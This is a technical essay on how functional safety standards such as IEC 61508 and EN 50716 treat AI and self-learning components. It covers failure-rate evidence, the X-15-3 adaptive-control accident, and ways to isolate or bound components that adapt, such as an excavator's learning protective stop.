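Engineers often cite IEC 61508 as advising against AI from SIL 2 upward. For example, Sovrano and Masetti (2022) write in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. They rely on row 5 of the software architecture table but leave out half of the row's title, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction".

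The row's full title is much narrower than AI in general. Most of the surrounding rows concern ways of coping with faults while a system is running, such as repeating a failed operation or giving up less important functions. Part 7 of the standard describes the technique in similar terms and is surprisingly favourable. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post from Analog Devices, quotes the 2010 edition as stating that AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". Taken literally, the row covers AI that helps a system supervise itself and correct its faults, which excludes a neural network that recognises people near an excavator.

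This narrow reading helps a developer less than it may seem to. A technique that is missing from the tables still has to conform to the rest of the standard, as IEC notes under the table on modelling. The reasons against the technique also apply to machine learning in general. Sovrano and Masetti list the properties that AI may endanger:

- correctness with respect to the safety requirements,
- freedom from faults built into the design,
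- simplicity and understandability,
- predictable behaviour,
- a design that people can verify and test.

Most of these are difficult for a network that detects people, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like in a camera image or work out from millions of parameters what the network will do. The row does not rule out the network, but a developer would find the standard's other requirements very hard to meet. Under both readings, SIL 1 is less restrictive than the higher levels, because the row contains no recommendation for that level and the other requirements are lighter.

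Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a running system reassigns its functions to other hardware after a fault, has the same grades. It need not involve AI, so the standard appears to discourage systems that rearrange themselves in use, whether or not they learn. An excavator that switches between three tested response curves does not reconfigure itself in this sense, because its program and hardware stay the same.

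The next edition will change how the standard deals with AI. IEC lists among the main changes a clarified scope based on "software technology classes", which sort software by how far existing safety methods can cover it. In a draft of Part 1 from the British standards body BSI, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification on AI. Even if the new edition keeps the old row, the row will matter less, because the class of the software will decide which requirements apply. The 2010 edition, including the row, remains in force until the new edition appears.

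### Rail, cars, aircraft and nuclear plants

The European rail standard EN 50716 is more explicit. Its software architecture table has a row called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which is not limited to fault correction. The row contains no recommendation for basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1, and is stricter for the grades above that.

A draft amendment of April 2026 followed misunderstandings about this row. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of it. The committee planned to acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical and to give examples. According to the draft, the table applies to the architecture of software that runs on the railway, not directly to developers' tools. A language model used to draft test cases for a signalling system would therefore not fall under the row, though the rules for support tools would still apply.

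The amendment does not loosen the technical requirements for the railway software itself. It gives four reasons why machine learning is hard to use there:

- The training data may not include every situation that matters.
- Testers cannot tell how much of the trained software they have covered.
- Nobody can easily confirm that the software has learned the correct function.
- Small deviations in the input can mislead the software, which has no grasp of causes.

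The draft states that it is "not yet possible to be confident" that existing techniques, or those under development, can solve these problems. This is a better argument for caution than the row in IEC 61508, because it explains what is missing and deals with machine learning as engineers now use it.

Sovrano and Masetti claim that two other standards, DO-178C for aircraft software and IEC 60880 for nuclear power plants, ban AI at high safety levels. They cite no specific clause in either standard, so the claim is hard to accept as it stands. DO-178C sets objectives, such as tracing code back to requirements and measuring test coverage, and does not list forbidden techniques. A neural network has difficulty meeting those objectives, so at the strictest levels the effect may be close to a ban. "Banned" may likewise describe the practical effect of IEC 60880.

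Some papers treat ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, as the exception that allows AI, because it does not mention AI. An engineer at Analog Devices also found no mention of AI, in a post written before the second edition came out, but concluded that carmakers should in theory fall back on IEC 61508. That seems the safer conclusion, because a carmaker who uses a neural network still has to satisfy everything else in ISO 26262, which gives no advice on how to show that the network is safe.

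### The dispute over whether safety levels work

Each SIL combines a target failure rate with a set of software methods, but the standard does not show that software developed by the SIL 3 methods will meet the SIL 3 rate. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the rates apply only to random hardware faults, and that safety standards do not define how effective the software methods have to be. IEC also notes that choosing techniques from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity, and that no algorithm for combining the techniques is correct for every application.

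The tables are hard to extend to machine learning because there is no measure of how effective they are. A new table for neural networks should be as effective at each level as the existing one is for ordinary software, but nobody can check this without such a measure. The list of techniques is also old. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024) note that most of the design techniques date from the twentieth century and that newer versions have replaced or substantially revised all the formal methods.

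The safety researchers Rolf Johansson and Philip Koopman accept that decades of experience with deployed systems suggest the standards help, but argue that engineers do not know exactly how, or how much each required activity contributes. The systems engineer Les Chambers disagrees in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering* (Chambers, 2025), a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers. In Chambers's experience, companies became far more disciplined when they first had to meet such a standard, because contracts worth millions depended on it. They wrote formal requirements, had independent people check the work and controlled versions. Engineers already knew they should do these things, but their companies had not done them.

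This account of how the standards help is plausible, but it rests on one engineer's career and does not compare failure rates. It also explains the benefit of having a strict standard better than the differences between levels. If the benefit comes mainly from discipline, the argument does not show that SIL 3 software is ten times as dependable as SIL 2 software. Still, weak evidence for the tables does not justify abandoning them. Earlier in the same discussion, Koopman admits that engineers struggle to explain why the old methods work, but he warns against adopting new ones and then learning from decades of accidents whether they are good enough.

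Adler and Klaes also argue that the tables are a poor fit for safety functions that respond to the details of a situation. A traditional protective function is simple. For example, it halts an excavator completely whenever a person is within three metres, even if the person is walking away, and on a busy site this could waste hours of work. A more flexible function would predict where the person is going and only slow the arm, or swing it the other way. It needs assumptions about how fast people walk, whether a heap of soil might hide a second worker, and what the sensor can detect. An infrared camera, to use Adler and Klaes's example, detects a worker only if the worker's clothing lets enough heat through.

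If one of these assumptions is wrong, the function can behave exactly as specified and still injure someone. The prescribed methods help developers implement a specification correctly, but they may not reveal that it left out a situation. Rueß and Burton (2022) similarly point out in *Safe AI* that certification requires a correct and complete specification before operation begins, which nobody can provide for a machine whose designers cannot fully describe its surroundings.

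One argument for these limits is that safety functions should stay simple, and the checklist of The 61508 Association requires developers to keep them as simple as practicable. This argument is strong for the excavator, where the main drawback is lost working time. It is weaker for a machine that cannot make itself safe by stopping, such as a car in moving traffic. Adler and Klaes propose instead that the manufacturer write a safety case that justifies the measures chosen for each system and states the assumptions behind them. Doubtful assumptions would then be easier to find, but assessors would have to judge each argument on its merits, without a fixed table to compare it with.

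The two sides are closer on AI than on conventional software. Adler and Klaes agree with Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues that the error rates of learned models are too high for the strictest SIL targets. Chambers defends the standards for conventional software but thinks they cannot be applied to control systems that contain AI, because they assume a complete and unambiguous specification that people can test. Chambers leaves several questions to the next generation of engineers, including how to validate an AI that keeps learning and changing its behaviour after delivery.

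## Why learning during operation undermines the safety evidence

When software changes itself in use, some kinds of safety evidence lose more value than others. Suppose the manufacturer lets the excavator's protective stop learn in use. A neural network scores each camera image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain a person, and the machine stops when the score exceeds a threshold. Every night, the software adjusts the network and the threshold using that day's images.

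### What remains of each kind of evidence

A specification for a fixed stop function lists when the machine must halt. If the function learns, the specification must also limit how it may change. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that machine-learning models usually lack a specification, and cites the slogan "data is the new specification". If so, retraining the excavator's stop function overnight on each day's images would change its specification, and nobody would review the new one before the morning shift.

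Researchers who work on self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself when conditions change, are more optimistic. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) surveyed this community, and over 70% of the 51 participants in the second stage believed that engineers can build such systems to cope with unanticipated changes. This is the opinion of people who develop the technology, and the survey also identified open challenges, particularly for systems with safety-critical requirements.

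Reviews keep part of their value because the program that carries out the learning stays the same, so reviewers who have checked it need not check it again. They cannot read millions of parameters, so they will also have examined the original training data. But after a few months the stop's behaviour depends partly on images from the site, which no reviewer has seen.

Old test results can mislead even if learning improves the software. At delivery, the network might miss people in 40 of 10,000 test images, and after a month of learning in only 30. If 25 of those 30 are images it used to get right, the original test report lists as safe 25 situations in which the stop no longer works. The software could repeat the stored tests every night, but this would not detect new failures in situations the tests don't include.

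Formal proofs are the most fragile evidence when they concern a particular set of parameters. Engineers might prove, for example, that slightly brightening a certain image never makes the network miss the person in it. The next nightly adjustment would invalidate that proof. Repeating it every night is rarely practical because the available methods can handle only networks of limited size or changes to a limited part of the input, as Bensalem and colleagues explain. Engineers can sometimes instead prove a property of the learning rule that holds for every version the rule can produce. Control engineers have done this for systems with few adjustable parameters.

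### Counting hours without a failure

Field experience accumulates while a machine works, so it might seem suitable evidence for a machine that keeps changing. The formula for failure-free test runs also applies to hours of operation if dangerous failures occur at a constant rate. To be 95% confident that this rate is below r per hour, an assessor needs ln(20) / r, or about 3 / r, hours of operation without a dangerous failure.

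The upper limit for SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the assessor needs 3 million hours without a failure. That is about 342 years for one machine running day and night. A fleet of 1,000 identical excavators, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take eighteen months, or 3,000 hours per machine. One dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

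The calculation treats the 1,000 excavators as one product. If each machine learns separately, they are no longer identical, and an assessor can count only a machine's own hours as evidence about it. If the software also changes every night, only the hours since the last change apply to the current version. A factory update that replaces the software on every machine also restarts the count, but the whole fleet then contributes to the new one.

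| What happens to the software | Failure-free hours for one version | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 machines run one version for 18 months | 3,000,000 | More than one in 1,000,000 hours |
| All 1,000 machines get a new version every month | 167,000 | More than one in 56,000 hours |
| Each machine differs but stays the same for 18 months | 3,000 | More than one in 1,000 hours |
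| Each machine differs and changes after every 8-hour shift | 8 | More than one in 2.7 hours |

Even monthly factory updates make the operating record too weak for SIL 1, which requires at most one failure in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer that frequently updates frozen components therefore has to rely mainly on the tests before each release. A machine that changes every night doesn't go through those tests, and each version runs for too few hours to provide the evidence instead.

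Even when the machines differ, the pooled record of three million failure-free hours supports a claim about the fleet's average failure rate during those eighteen months. But the average can be low even if one machine is dangerous. If one excavator had learned something that made its stop fail once every thousand hours, and the other 999 never failed, the fleet would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. The machines have also kept learning since the eighteen months ended, so the average may no longer hold.

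Even for frozen software, the calculation depends on several assumptions. The future conditions of use have to resemble those of the trial. An excavator that works alone in a quarry accumulates hours without anyone approaching it, so those hours provide little evidence about the stop. Somebody also has to notice every failure, but a stop that misses a worker may leave no trace if the bucket is elsewhere at the time. Finally, the formula assumes that a failure in one hour does not affect the chance of failure in the next. This assumption is the easiest to relax. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) both develop methods for tests that are not independent.

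### Carrying evidence over from one version to the next

Restarting the count from zero after every change seems too strict. For example, correcting a spelling mistake on the display would not make 3 million hours of experience with the stop irrelevant.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses earlier evidence without overstating it. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the least favourable failure rate compatible with them. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure.

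A simple version of the idea starts with an assessor who is 90% confident that the stop contains no dangerous fault, and who has no opinion about the failure rate r if it does contain one. After T hours without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next T hours is

0.1 × x × (1 − x) / (0.9 + 0.1 × x), where x = e^(−rT)

This chance never exceeds 2.6%, whatever r is. Three million hours without failure would therefore justify at least 97.4% confidence that the next 3 million will also be free of failures, provided the software and its conditions of use stay the same.

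*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two extensions of the method to self-driving vehicle software that changes. One uses safe operation before a change as evidence of safety afterwards, assuming the change is an improvement. The other combines earlier operation with prior confidence that the software is free of faults, which helps when there is little experience with the new version.

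These methods suit occasional changes that somebody has examined. An assessor who is 99% sure that a change is harmless loses little confidence by accepting it. But if the risks are independent, the chance that a hundred such nightly changes are all harmless is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To remain 90% sure that all the changes in a working year of 250 were harmless, the assessor would have to be 99.96% sure of each one. Nobody could reach that confidence by inspecting the changes individually, so the engineers would need an argument that covers all of them at once, such as one based on a tested limit on how much learning can alter the software.

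Prior confidence that software has no faults is also much easier to justify for a short program than for a camera network. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect machine-learning model exists for any real-world application, because failures are so easy to find. If they are right, an assessor cannot start from the 90% confidence in the example and loses much of the benefit of the earlier hours.

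### Spending part of the hardware budget on a model's errors

An assessor could also try to calculate how often a model will be wrong, instead of waiting for the fleet to accumulate hours. For this purpose, Braband and Schäbe propose counting a model's errors toward the hardware failure rate. They compare machine learning to fitting a line through points on a graph, a procedure whose errors statisticians know how to estimate. In their view, a safety function with a predictable error rate does not have to be predictable in every case.

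Their worked example sorts objects into two classes, "left" and "right", using one measured number. On the excavator, "left" could stand for a person and "right" for an empty view. Each class follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the software calls everything above a threshold "right". The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the average and spread of each class from samples.
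2. Replace these estimates with the least favourable values inside their confidence limits, and calculate the chance α that the software mistakes a "left" object for a "right" one.
3. Add 2γ to allow for the chance that the true values lie outside the confidence limits.

A SIL 1 function that people rarely need may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this budget to the hardware and half to the model:

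0.1 = 0.05 (hardware) + 0.025 (α) + 2 × 0.0125 (γ)

The calculation becomes less convincing at higher levels. With an α of 0.025, the threshold lies about two standard deviations from the average for people. SIL 4 allows one failure in 10,000 demands, so the same split makes α a thousand times smaller and moves the threshold to about four standard deviations. The result then depends on the shape of the bell curve so far from the average that only one person in 40,000 lies beyond the threshold, and nobody can check that shape with a few hundred samples. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the engineers know the true model. They pose a slightly harder case, sorting points on a plane into two classes when the model is unknown, as an open research problem.

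Because such errors are systematic, not random, a second copy of the network adds no protection. If each of two relays fails independently on one demand in 100, both fail together on one in 10,000. But two copies of a network that misses one worker in 100 will miss the same worker. The errors also cluster. The network may keep missing a worker in a dark coat for as long as the coat and the light stay the same, whereas a random error would probably disappear in the next image. *Einsatz und Qualifizierung von Methoden der künstlichen Intelligenz in kerntechnischen Anlagen* ("Use and qualification of artificial-intelligence methods in nuclear facilities"; Gebhardt, Mbonjo and Shvab, 2024) likewise treats the conflict between required determinism and the stochastic nature of AI as a question for assessors.

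Because situations vary, even predictable software has a failure probability, which Bensalem and colleagues define by adding up the chances of all the situations that the model gets wrong:

p = Σ (chance of each situation in which the model errs)

Braband and Schäbe equate p with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. This seems correct, and it answers the claim that such errors can have no rate. But p is specific to a particular model in particular conditions, so a manufacturer cannot look it up for a network as it might for a relay. Giving p a separate entry in the safety case would make this clearer than including it in the failure budget for hardware. Braband and Schäbe also concede that a model may have "systematic flaws" if its developers cannot justify its form and its data, and an allowance for random errors does not cover those flaws.

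Braband and Schäbe's proposal fails for self-learning systems because it requires all copies to be similar after training and to work in similar environments. Excavators that learn separately do so because their sites differ, and their learned behavior soon differs too.

### How learning in use goes wrong

Drift is a gradual change in the conditions of use, and it affects frozen components as well. Suppose a detector misses one person in 100,000 in daylight and one in 1,000 at dusk. In summer, when 1% of encounters happen at dusk, it misses about two people in 100,000. In winter, when 20% do, it misses about 21 in 100,000, roughly ten times as many, even though the software has not changed. This is a good argument for learning in use, since a stop function that adapted to the winter light might lose less of its performance.

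But adapting to winter can make the stop worse in summer. If a simple rule computes each day's setting as 99% of the previous one plus 1% of a value from that day's data, the factory setting loses half its influence in 69 days and 90% in about 230. In a neural network, the same parameters serve many situations, so training on new images can overwrite what the network learned from old ones, which engineers call forgetting. Forgetting is particularly dangerous for rare situations. Test engineers may have included hundreds of images of someone kneeling behind the excavator, but the site may not provide another for years.

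A system's actions also affect the data it learns from. Each time the excavator halts for a heap of sand, the operator presses a button marked "false alarm", and the software raises the threshold by 0.001. Each time somebody reports that the stop missed a person, the software lowers it by 0.05. The two corrections balance only if people file one report for every fifty false alarms. In a month with 200 false alarms and no reports, the threshold climbs from 0.5 to 0.7. Operators notice every needless halt, but they may not notice a missed person unless somebody gets hurt. As the threshold rises, needless halts become rarer and operators grow happier with the machine.

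The data may also be unrepresentative. On a site where everyone wears an orange vest, the stop could learn to detect orange and then miss a visitor in a grey coat. Summary statistics may not reveal the problem. Braband and Schäbe reproduce four data sets by the statistician Francis Anscombe that agree on all the usual measures to at least two decimal places. One fits a straight line well, one follows a curve, and in another a single distant point determines the slope of the line. Plotting the points shows the differences, but nobody is there to look at a plot when software learns overnight.

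An impatient operator could also exploit this weakness by tampering, pressing the false-alarm button every time the machine halts, even when a colleague is there. With a factory update, an engineer has a chance to notice that one machine has ten times as many reported false alarms as the others. But if the excavator learns by itself, the false labels take effect the next morning.

### The X-15-3 accident

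Flight records from the 1960s show several of these problems in an aircraft whose control system adjusted itself. The X-15 was a single-seat American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and its engine took it as high as 354,200 feet before it glided back to land. A small movement of the tail surfaces turned the plane sharply at low altitude but barely turned it near the top of its flight, where there was almost no air.

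A flight control system corrects unwanted rotation by moving the tail, and its gain is the amount of movement for a given error. In thin air the gain has to be high, but in dense air a high gain makes the plane shake. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive system called the MH-96, which set them automatically. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked:

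1. A simple model calculated how fast the plane should be rotating in response to the pilot's stick.
2. The system compared this with the measured rotation and multiplied the difference by the gain to move the tail surfaces.
3. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability.
4. When the oscillation exceeded a preset size, it lowered the gain again.

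The MH-96 adjusted only one number for each of the three axes of rotation, between a fixed minimum and maximum. It had no training data or neural network, and it was not machine learning in today's sense. But because it changed the plane's controls using signals measured in flight, it raises the same question about evidence as a self-learning system.

The MH-96 was mostly a success. Pilots preferred it to the fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere because it damped the plane's motion sooner during re-entry. It compensated for electronic faults so well that pilots generally did not notice them. But some pilots were uncomfortable when it hid familiar cues, such as the change in balance that normally confirms that the landing gear has moved.

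NASA's records describe failures that closely resemble those of learning software. When the plane moved too little to provide a useful signal, the gains drifted above the safe value. Electrical noise resembled oscillation and drove the gains down, once so far that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the plane in thin air. Large commands from the pilot could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights, this briefly left the plane uncontrollable in roll. The engineers had tested an earlier version on an F-101 fighter, but its controls had much less slack, so the tests did not reveal how badly slack would disturb the gains.

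On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight from the launch to the break-up:

- 10:30:07: The B-52 released the plane.
- 10:31:07: A motor in a wing-tip experiment began to spark and disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes.
- 10:31:28: Adams reported warning lights for the computer and the instruments.
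- 10:31:40: Adams began a planned rocking of the wings but banked too far, and the nose began to drift to the right.
- 10:32:28: Adams reported losing the automatic damping in pitch and roll.
- 10:33:05: Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets but apparently forgot to switch off the MH-96.
- 10:33:25: The flight controller told Adams that the plane was in "real good shape".
- 10:34:01: Adams reported a spin.
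- 10:34:30: After three turns, the plane came out of the spin into an upside-down dive.
- 10:34:37: The MH-96 began to oscillate and drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second.
- 10:34:54: The plane began to break up.

Adams died in the accident. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

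Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from the oscillating tail surfaces destroyed the plane, and they think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the MH-96. But they trace the start of the accident to the sparking motor, which nobody had tested for flight conditions because management did not require it. One instrument displayed different information in two modes, and Adams apparently read it as if it were in the other mode. Ground control kept reassuring him despite clear signs of trouble. Barshi and colleagues believe the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) similarly emphasises how failures of power, controls and instruments together influenced the pilot's decisions.

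According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original investigation considered vertigo a contributing cause because it seemed to explain why Adams did not notice the nose drifting. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation and find no evidence that disorientation affected the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. The misread instrument and the heavy workload explain the error at least as well.

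The good record before the accident was weak evidence of safety. By the same rule of three, 64 flights without losing the plane could rule out only a loss rate above about one in 21. The two flights with a temporary loss of roll control were more informative, because they had already revealed the dangerous behaviour.

The accident also suggests that testing the range of permitted settings is not enough to make adaptation safe. The MH-96 could never choose a gain outside its limits, yet NASA partly blames the earlier losses of control on a pitch gain at its permitted maximum, which was useful in thin air but far too high for the conditions at the time. Engineers therefore have to test settings in the conditions in which the system might choose them, and test the transitions between settings. For an excavator that learns one joystick value, this means trying the fastest setting with a full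 bucket on a slope as well as on level ground.

In the 2008 paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the plane. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, entered a spinning dive and developed the oscillation. The model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the pilot's recovery from the spin.

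They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller whose stability they could prove mathematically. It estimates how much of the error comes from the tail surfaces reaching their limits, subtracts that part and adapts only to the rest. This addresses a known weakness of the MH-96, which could increase its gain when the tail surfaces were already moving as fast as they could. In the simulation, the new controller recovered from the same fault and completed the manoeuvre.

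This is good evidence that a control system can adapt in flight and still have a proof of stability. The proof covers every value that the adaptation can reach, but only if the faults have the assumed form and the engineers know the limits of the tail surfaces. Dydek and colleagues go much further, concluding that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. Their evidence is a simulation of one kind of fault, which did not include pilots misreading instruments or ground controllers overlooking warnings.

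## Separating or bounding a component that adapts

A proof of stability covers only the faults assumed in it, so the damage an adapting component can do under other faults also matters. Designers can keep the component away from the safety functions or let it influence them within limits. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) sorts these arrangements into four types.

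### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber divide an adaptive machine into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which observes it and changes its settings. Their example is a water heater. The operator chooses a temperature, and a controller adjusts the heating element. Three gains determine how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, to past errors and to how fast the error is changing. The managing system changes the gains so that the water reaches a higher chosen temperature in less than 60 seconds. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for longer than two seconds.

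| Type | Effect of the adaptation on safety functions | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The adaptation cannot interfere with the safety functions |
| I | Possible, but engineers define every option before delivery and show that it is safe in all permitted conditions | The machine uses only these options and changes between them safely |
| II | Possible; engineers define every option before delivery, but each is safe only under stated conditions | In addition, the conditions hold when the machine applies an option, and the machine copes if they cease to hold |
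| III | Possible, and engineers cannot define the options in advance | The machine's own checks are suitable, it rejects options that fail them, and it responds to warning signs in use |

The safety case is complete at delivery for Types 0 and I, but for Types II and III the managing system adds data to it while the machine is in use.

Systems that learn can be of different types. A heater that learns which of ten tested settings works best is Type I, while one that generates new settings is Type III. The German ethics commission's restriction does not distinguish between them, since both are self-learning systems.

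The taxonomy has had little testing. Diemert and Weber applied it only to this imaginary heater and acknowledge that they may have missed other types or made the requirements too demanding for practical use.

### Type 0: showing independence

In the Type 0 heater, a separate run-time monitor measures the temperature of the outgoing water. If the temperature exceeds 90 °C, the monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds. The managing system can then choose bad gains without creating the hazard, provided that the monitor is reliable and no adaptation can impair it. Diemert and Weber would probably recommend this design for a real heater. They developed the other types for machines that cannot use it.

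Independence means that a fault in one component cannot cause a failure in another. To show that two components are independent, engineers have to examine every route by which a fault could spread. Running the components on separate computers closes most of these routes. Diemert and Weber give the example of a delivery robot that adapts to local accents. Its speech software can run on its own computer and network, with no connection to the software that steers the robot.

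An adaptive program and a safety function that run on the same computer need partitions between them. A memory protection unit, a circuit in the processor, blocks each program from writing to the other's memory. A scheduler gives each program a fixed slice of processor time, so a program stuck in a loop cannot delay the other. The adaptive program should be able to read values from the safety function but not send it any. The operating system that enforces these rules needs the same safety level as the most critical program it protects, because a fault in the operating system could break the partitions.

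Engineers also look for common causes, which are single events that affect both components, such as a voltage dip or the failure of a shared sensor. Suppose the adaptive component commands a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and the protective stop fails to prevent one in 1,000 of these movements. If the two failures are independent, they occur together once in a million hours. But if 5% of the dangerous movements result from voltage dips that also disable the stop, both fail about once in 20,000 hours, or fifty times as often. Separate power supplies and sensors remove these two causes, but water could still disable both components if they share an electronics box.

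If developers cannot show independence, IEC 61508 requires them to treat all the software as having the highest safety level of any part. Suppose an adaptive program that only adjusts a display crashes once in 1,000 hours, and one crash in a hundred also blocks the excavator's protective stop. These crashes alone would make the stop fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate ten times the SIL 2 limit, however carefully the stop was developed. The adaptive program would therefore need to meet SIL 2 as well, so it could no longer rewrite itself overnight.

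Suppose the excavator's operator adaptation and protective stop run in separate partitions on one computer. Both use a sensor that measures the angle of the rotating upper body. The adaptation uses the angle to learn how fast the operator swings the upper body, and the stop uses it to work out which ground the bucket is about to cross.

Suppose a programming error makes the learning routine write past the end of its memory and then loop forever. The memory protection unit blocks the write. The scheduler interrupts the routine at the end of its time slice and runs the stop function as usual. The joystick response no longer adapts, but the excavator still stops for people.

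Partitions do not stop every fault. The adaptation software could change a setting inside the angle sensor to get smoother data, causing the sensor to report the angle half a second late. The partitions would be intact, and the stop function would process its data correctly. But if the upper body were turning at 60 degrees a second, it would be 30 degrees ahead of the reported angle. At a reach of 8 metres, the bucket would be about 4 metres from its calculated position, and the stop function might be monitoring the wrong area. The designers could prevent this by giving the adaptation software read-only access to the sensor or by giving the stop function its own sensor.

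Faults can also spread through the mechanics. With the same braking force, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If the bucket normally needs 2 metres to stop and the adaptation makes the arm 30% faster, it needs 2 × 1.3², or about 3.4 metres. A stop that reacts at 3 metres is then too late, even if it has its own computer, sensors and power supply. So adapting the display can be Type 0, but adapting the joystick response is Type 0 only if something outside the adaptation limits the arm's speed.

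### Types I and II: choosing among tested options

The Type I heater needs no separate monitor. Engineers select ten sets of gains and show by analysis and simulation that none of them can overheat the water under any permitted conditions. They must also show that the managing system applies only those ten sets. Diemert and Weber allow infinitely many options, such as every gain between two limits, if the engineers can show that all of them are safe. An excavator that learns a joystick response between 90% and 110% of the factory setting could qualify in the same way.

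According to Diemert and Weber, learning cannot affect safety if it only selects among options that are each safe. This is true only if switching between the options is also safe, which their taxonomy lists as a separate requirement. If a learned rule switched between a gentle and a fast joystick curve several times during one swing, the arm could jerk even though each curve was safe. The designers could prevent this by allowing changes only while the arm is at rest.

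Type I is demanding because every option must be safe in all permitted conditions. The adaptive control system of X-15-3 would not have qualified, since its highest gain was suitable only in thin air. Type II allows such settings, but only in the conditions where each is safe.

The Type II heater starts with option 1, a cautious setting that is safe for a wide range of water supplies. Suppose its owner installs it in a northern town, where the water flows fast and is colder than 2 °C. The managing system collects data for an extended period. If the statistics show that the supply is consistently cold and fast, the system switches to option 9, which heats far more aggressively, and records the new restriction in the safety case.

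This is safe only as long as the water stays cold and flows fast. In summer, option 9 might overheat it. The safety case therefore has to show that the heater can handle such a change or that the change is sufficiently unlikely. Diemert and Weber also require every Type II adaptation to narrow the permitted conditions further. Taken literally, this forbids the obvious response to warmer water, which is to return to option 1. The taxonomy probably needs an exception for returning to a cautious default.

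The limits that a monitor enforces can depend on the conditions as well. Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), an article from a German research institute, discusses a set of formulas for the distance that a self-driving car should keep from other vehicles. One of their parameters is the maximum deceleration, which is lower on a wet or snowy road than on a dry one. The distance a car needs to stop is

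d = v² / (2b)

where v is its speed and b its deceleration. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road needs 25 metres, but if it can manage only 2 m/s² on snow, it needs 100 metres. With a fixed value for snow, the car would keep an enormous distance all summer. With a fixed value for dry roads, it would follow far too closely in winter. A monitor that adjusts this value avoids both problems, but it has to recognise snow reliably.

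Fraunhofer also describes a small driverless bus that uses different safety concepts at different speeds. Above 5 km/h, the bus stops as soon as a pedestrian gets too close. With this rule alone, it would never start again in a crowd, so from a standstill it creeps forward into gaps and monitors whether people are paying attention and moving out of the way. Engineers define both concepts and the rules for switching between them before delivery.

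The article accepts such run-time decisions because "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow". By this standard, even a system that calculates collision probabilities does not judge risk, because engineers have already decided which probabilities are acceptable. Fraunhofer wants engineers to keep making this decision and warns that safety becomes harder to show as the machine does more of the reasoning.

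### Type III: producing the evidence in use

In the Type III heater, a neural network replaces the three-gain controller. The managing system can change the network's parameters and even its number of layers, so nobody can check every version in advance. The managing system runs each candidate through simulations designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. If the candidate passes, the managing system installs it and adds the results to the safety case. It then measures how long the outgoing water is above 85.5 °C, which is within 5% of the limit. If this exceeds, for example, 60 seconds in an hour, the managing system resets the controller.

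The simulations have to be very thorough to provide much assurance. If a network would overheat the water in one of every 1,000 situations, the chance that it passes 1,000 randomly chosen simulations is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the managing system tries three such networks, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. Simulations aimed at specific dangers can do better than random ones, but only for dangers the engineers thought of. Diemert and Weber accept that some uncertainty remains, so they add the monitoring in use.

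RoboSAPIENS, a European research project that began in January 2024, plans to develop this approach for robots. *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, by Larsen, Ali and colleagues, describes a robot that takes apart old laptops and encounters a screw it cannot remove. The robot's software would look for the cause, plan to use a different tool or force, and test the plan in simulation before carrying it out. A separate run-time monitor would check the commands the adaptation software sends to the robot, because the assumptions behind the simulation could be wrong.

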